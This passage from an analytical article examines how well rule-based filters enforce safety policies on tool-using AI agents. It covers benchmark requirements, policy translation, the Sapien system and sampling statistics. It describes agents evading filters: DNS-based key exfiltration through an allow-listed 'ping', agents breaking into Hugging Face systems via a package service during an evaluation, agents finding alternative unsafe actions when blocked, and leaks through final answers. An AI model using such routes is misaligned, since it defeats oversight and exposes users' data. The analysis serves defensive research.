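Sensors also miss things, and Kim and colleagues' shielded robot still had a few collisions as a result. A clear path and a path with a thin post between two of the robot's distance beams can produce the same readings. By the argument above, no shield that uses only these readings can treat both paths correctly.

A camera might capture the post, but a program would have to recognize it in the image. The designers would have replaced a missing field with one that is sometimes wrong. That may well be an improvement, but neither version lets the designers prove that the robot won't hit a post.

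A wrong model of the environment is a separate problem. In the water tank, the inflow was higher than the model allowed, so the filter predicted the wrong consequences even though it had the correct water level.

### How many requirements a program can enforce

Some requirements don't need a difficult labelling step. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* is the most direct attempt to count them. It first reviews 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of tool-using agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no security or safety requirements, and 19 gave only broad goals, such as an instruction to refuse "anything unsafe" that didn't explain what is unsafe. Only seven stated requirements that can be checked from the agent's actions, and five had too little information to classify.

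The researchers then examined three policies sentence by sentence or rule by rule. Two came from benchmarks with verifiable requirements. They had language models generate the third, a medical records policy of 88 requirements, partly through an automated hazard analysis. They removed statements that were not requirements on the agent and asked whether ordinary program code could enforce each of the others.

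| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements considered | Enforceable by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | airline bookings | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 need only simple measures, such as checking a call's arguments against a database or showing a fixed confirmation prompt. Just five need rules about the order of events or the flow of information. The other 33 requirements fall into four groups:

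- Style: a medical assistant must remain neutral and not offer medical judgement.
- Invented information: the agent must not tell the customer anything that didn't come from her or from a tool.
- Procedure: the agent must ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Common sense: the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it".

The researchers point out that some of these rules become enforceable in a different form. A developer could enforce the order of questions by splitting the booking between two agents, one for each stage. For the compensation rule, a filter could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can apply this rule without error, but the filter also blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I want money back for this delay". The developer has solved the labelling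 problem by changing the policy, which may be reasonable if someone chooses to do so deliberately.

The researchers call 74% a conservative lower bound, because other techniques might enforce more. This is fair for these three policies, but most of the 80 benchmarks had no requirements precise enough to include. The researchers also counted a requirement as "enforceable" if they judged that a program with the necessary knowledge could enforce it. For the medical policy, they built checks for only 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. Ten of the other 11 needed expertise they didn't have, such as which units are appropriate for each drug.

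Without a filter, GPT-4o broke enforceable requirements in 52% of the airline tasks and GPT-5 in 20%. With the filter, neither broke any, and both completed at least as many tasks. The violation counts with the filter are zero by design, because the same code blocks violations and counts them. If a check encodes its requirement incorrectly, the violations it misses aren't counted.

### Whether a rule means the same as its sentence

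Language models often write formal statements that are valid in form but wrong in meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce the safety of agents' plans. It reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) had the right meaning. PDDL describes planning problems through their starting conditions, goals and possible actions.

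These figures don't apply directly to filter rules, because a planning problem is a different kind of text from a refund policy. AutoCedar did far better, but it had much more explicit requirements and feedback from a solver. Dantas and colleagues also give the evidence in their field the lowest possible certainty rating for seven of their nine main findings.

A better translator would not remove the need to check its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives an exact criterion for a correct translation, called mutual entailment. The written policy N and the formal policy P must agree on every authorization decision in every state that the system can reach. The paper then argues that nobody can check this directly:

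1. To compare P with N in a given state, one needs N's verdict there.
2. N is in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous at every level, so someone or something has to interpret it.
3. If a program does this automatically, its interpretation is only probably right, and so is the result of the comparison.

This argument is convincing about showing that a translation is right, but showing that one is wrong is easier because a single clear case is enough. Replaying old conversations exposed one such case, a telecom rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. If reviewers find no error, the translation may still be wrong in a case they did not consider.

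The paper proposes three ways to weaken the criterion and describes each as an open research problem. Developers could define the policy's terms in advance, such as which data counts as sensitive. They could restrict the language of the written policy to make comparisons more reliable. Or they could look for translation methods with a limit on how far the two policies can differ.

A company can also make the formal policy the official one, which leaves no second text for the policy to contradict. The company still has to decide whether this is the policy it wants, which it cannot determine by comparing formulas.

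Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe the same limit for Cedar. Their system puts a proxy between an agent and its tools. A connector translates each call into typed objects, and Cedar rules determine which calls may pass. They say static analysis can find conflicts, rules without effect and rule sets that refuse everything, but it can't establish that the rules match what the organization intends, so a person remains responsible for that.

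Even the findings about conflicts hold only if the analyser's schema faithfully represents the connector's translation. If the connector labels a public comment as an internal note, the analyser's results are still true of the rules, but they no longer describe what happens to the comment. The released prototype doesn't include such a schema, and Millstone and colleagues did not run the analysis on it.

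### Actions that never reach the filter

A filter has no effect on an action that takes a route the filter doesn't check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case involving the coding agent Claude Code, which needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses. Its list of commands that needed no approval included "ping", which tests a network connection. Before "ping" contacts a server, the computer looks up the server's name. An attacker's hidden instructions could make the agent put a secret key into that name, and the lookup would then send the key out of the machine.

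The other case is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. The agents' direct internet connections were restricted, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf. They could also use it to exchange messages with runs that were supposed to be isolated. A perfect set of rules for direct connections would not have prevented any of this.

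The agent's written answer can also disclose protected information, because it isn't a tool call and the filter doesn't check it. In the main comparison of a benchmark with 3,621 trials, Millstone and colleagues reduced the rate of forbidden disclosures and actions from 57.6% to 0.2%. But four of the final answers still contained the exact text of a protected value that had never entered the agent's context. In another trial, the agent made inferences about hidden records from the number of rows the filter let through.

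Agents can also try other actions when a filter blocks their first one. Dantas and colleagues cite a study on customer-service tasks in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single study, so its numbers need replication before anyone relies on them.

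### Refusing when a value is unknown

One common way to handle the labelling problem is to let the labelling step return "unknown" and refuse the action whenever a rule needs the missing value. This blocks, for example, the refunds that rule 3 allowed to customers whose verification status was unknown.

But the policy works only if the labelling step outputs "unknown" when it can't tell. Suppose it labels 1,000 messages from people who falsely claim to have returned an item, 900 as "unknown" and 100 as "yes". Refusing on "unknown" stops the 900 but not the other 100, and an attacker will try to write a message that gets labelled "yes".

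A filter that refuses requests with unknown fields also refuses honest customers whose messages are unclear. If the labelling step returns "unknown" for 200 out of 1,000 honest customers, the filter refuses all 200. The shop also has to exempt the tools that could fill in the unknown fields, such as the verification tool.

A less drastic response to uncertainty is to allow the action with restrictions. *ToolGuardian* includes this verdict. When given evidence from trial runs, its logic rules rejected none of the eight harmless tools, but they restricted all eight, so this option also has a drawback.

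### Letting a language model narrow the permissions

A language model can judge some things that ordinary code can't, such as whether an email accurately summarizes a document. But injected text may mislead the model. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, limit the damage by using the model's judgements only to remove permissions.

Sapien generates a policy for each task from the user's request and the tool documentation, before the agent reads any outside material. For the request "summarize notes.md and email it to Alice", the policy allows only one email, sent to Alice's address after the agent has read the file. A language model then checks whether the email is a faithful summary of the file.

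Let D be the set of calls that the fixed conditions permit and M the set that the model approves. The filter permits D ∩ M, which is a subset of D. If injected text makes the model approve every call, the filter permits all of D, so the agent can send a false summary, but only to Alice. If an allow rule depends on a model's judgement and has no such fixed limit, fooling the model can make the filter permit calls that it would otherwise block. VEPA's allow rules can fail in this way because a language model supplies some of the values they test.

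Tiffany and colleagues tested how much protection remains in the worst case, where an attacker fully controls the agent and every model-judged condition passes. They checked whether the policy still allowed any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by a list of allowed tools | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 83–87% | 93–95% |
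| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32% | 65% |

Toolathlon's tasks are longer, and its attacks use tools that the user's task needs anyway. On both benchmarks, more than four-fifths of the attacks that got through were semantic, meaning that only the content distinguished the harmful action from a legitimate one. For instance, an agent compiling interview feedback might change a rejection into a strong recommendation. The fixed conditions don't help in these cases, so stopping the attack depends entirely on the model's judgement. The test deliberately counts only the attacks that the fixed conditions block, so it doesn't show how many of the semantic attacks the model would catch.

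The narrowing argument also covers errors in only one direction. If the model wrongly answers "no", D ∩ M may be empty, which would block the task. In one test, the model rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the system had stored the order as a one-time payment. The agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks with Sapien than without it.

Finally, D can be no better than the policy a language model wrote. One of Sapien's policies restricted a parameter under the wrong name and left the real one unrestricted, much like the confusion between "recipient" and "recipients" in NOMOS. Tiffany and colleagues note that comparing policies with the tools' declared parameters would catch this error. That comparison would miss a policy that uses the right names but allows too much.

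### Testing a sample

Even if nobody can prove that the labelling step is right, testers can measure how often the complete filter is wrong. They can take a random sample of real calls, have people decide the correct verdict for each from the raw input, and compare those verdicts with the filter's. A wrong verdict from the filter counts as a miss.

Suppose each call has the same independent probability p of a miss. The probability of finding none in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For 3,000 calls without a miss,

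(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The bound is about 0.1%, or up to 1,000 misses in a million calls. It is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of calls reviewed without finding a miss. To lower the bound to one miss in a million, the reviewers would need to check about three million calls without finding a miss. At one minute per call, that would take 50,000 hours.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every miss. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%. It also assumes that the calls are independent, so 3,000 calls from 30 long conversations provide much less evidence than 3,000 calls from different customers.

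A filter that allows every call can also have a low overall rate. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 3,000 calls has a 74% chance of containing no dangerous calls, so the filter will probably pass without a single miss. To measure how well a filter stops dangerous calls, reviewers need a sample of dangerous calls, which are hard to collect because they are rare.

The bound holds only for inputs like those in the sample. For example, the labelling step might always misread messages forwarded from a certain email program, and such messages might account for one call in 10,000. The sample would probably not reveal this fault either. If a large business customer then adopted the program and these messages rose to 5% of all calls, the miss rate would be at least 5%, or 50 times the bound, even though the filter and its rules hadn't changed. Regular new samples would reveal the shift,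 but only after some of the errors had occurred.

Sampling gives no bound on the miss rate against an adversary, because the attacker chooses the inputs. Even an unskilled attacker can get past the filter by repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it, and the miss rate for those calls is close to 100%.
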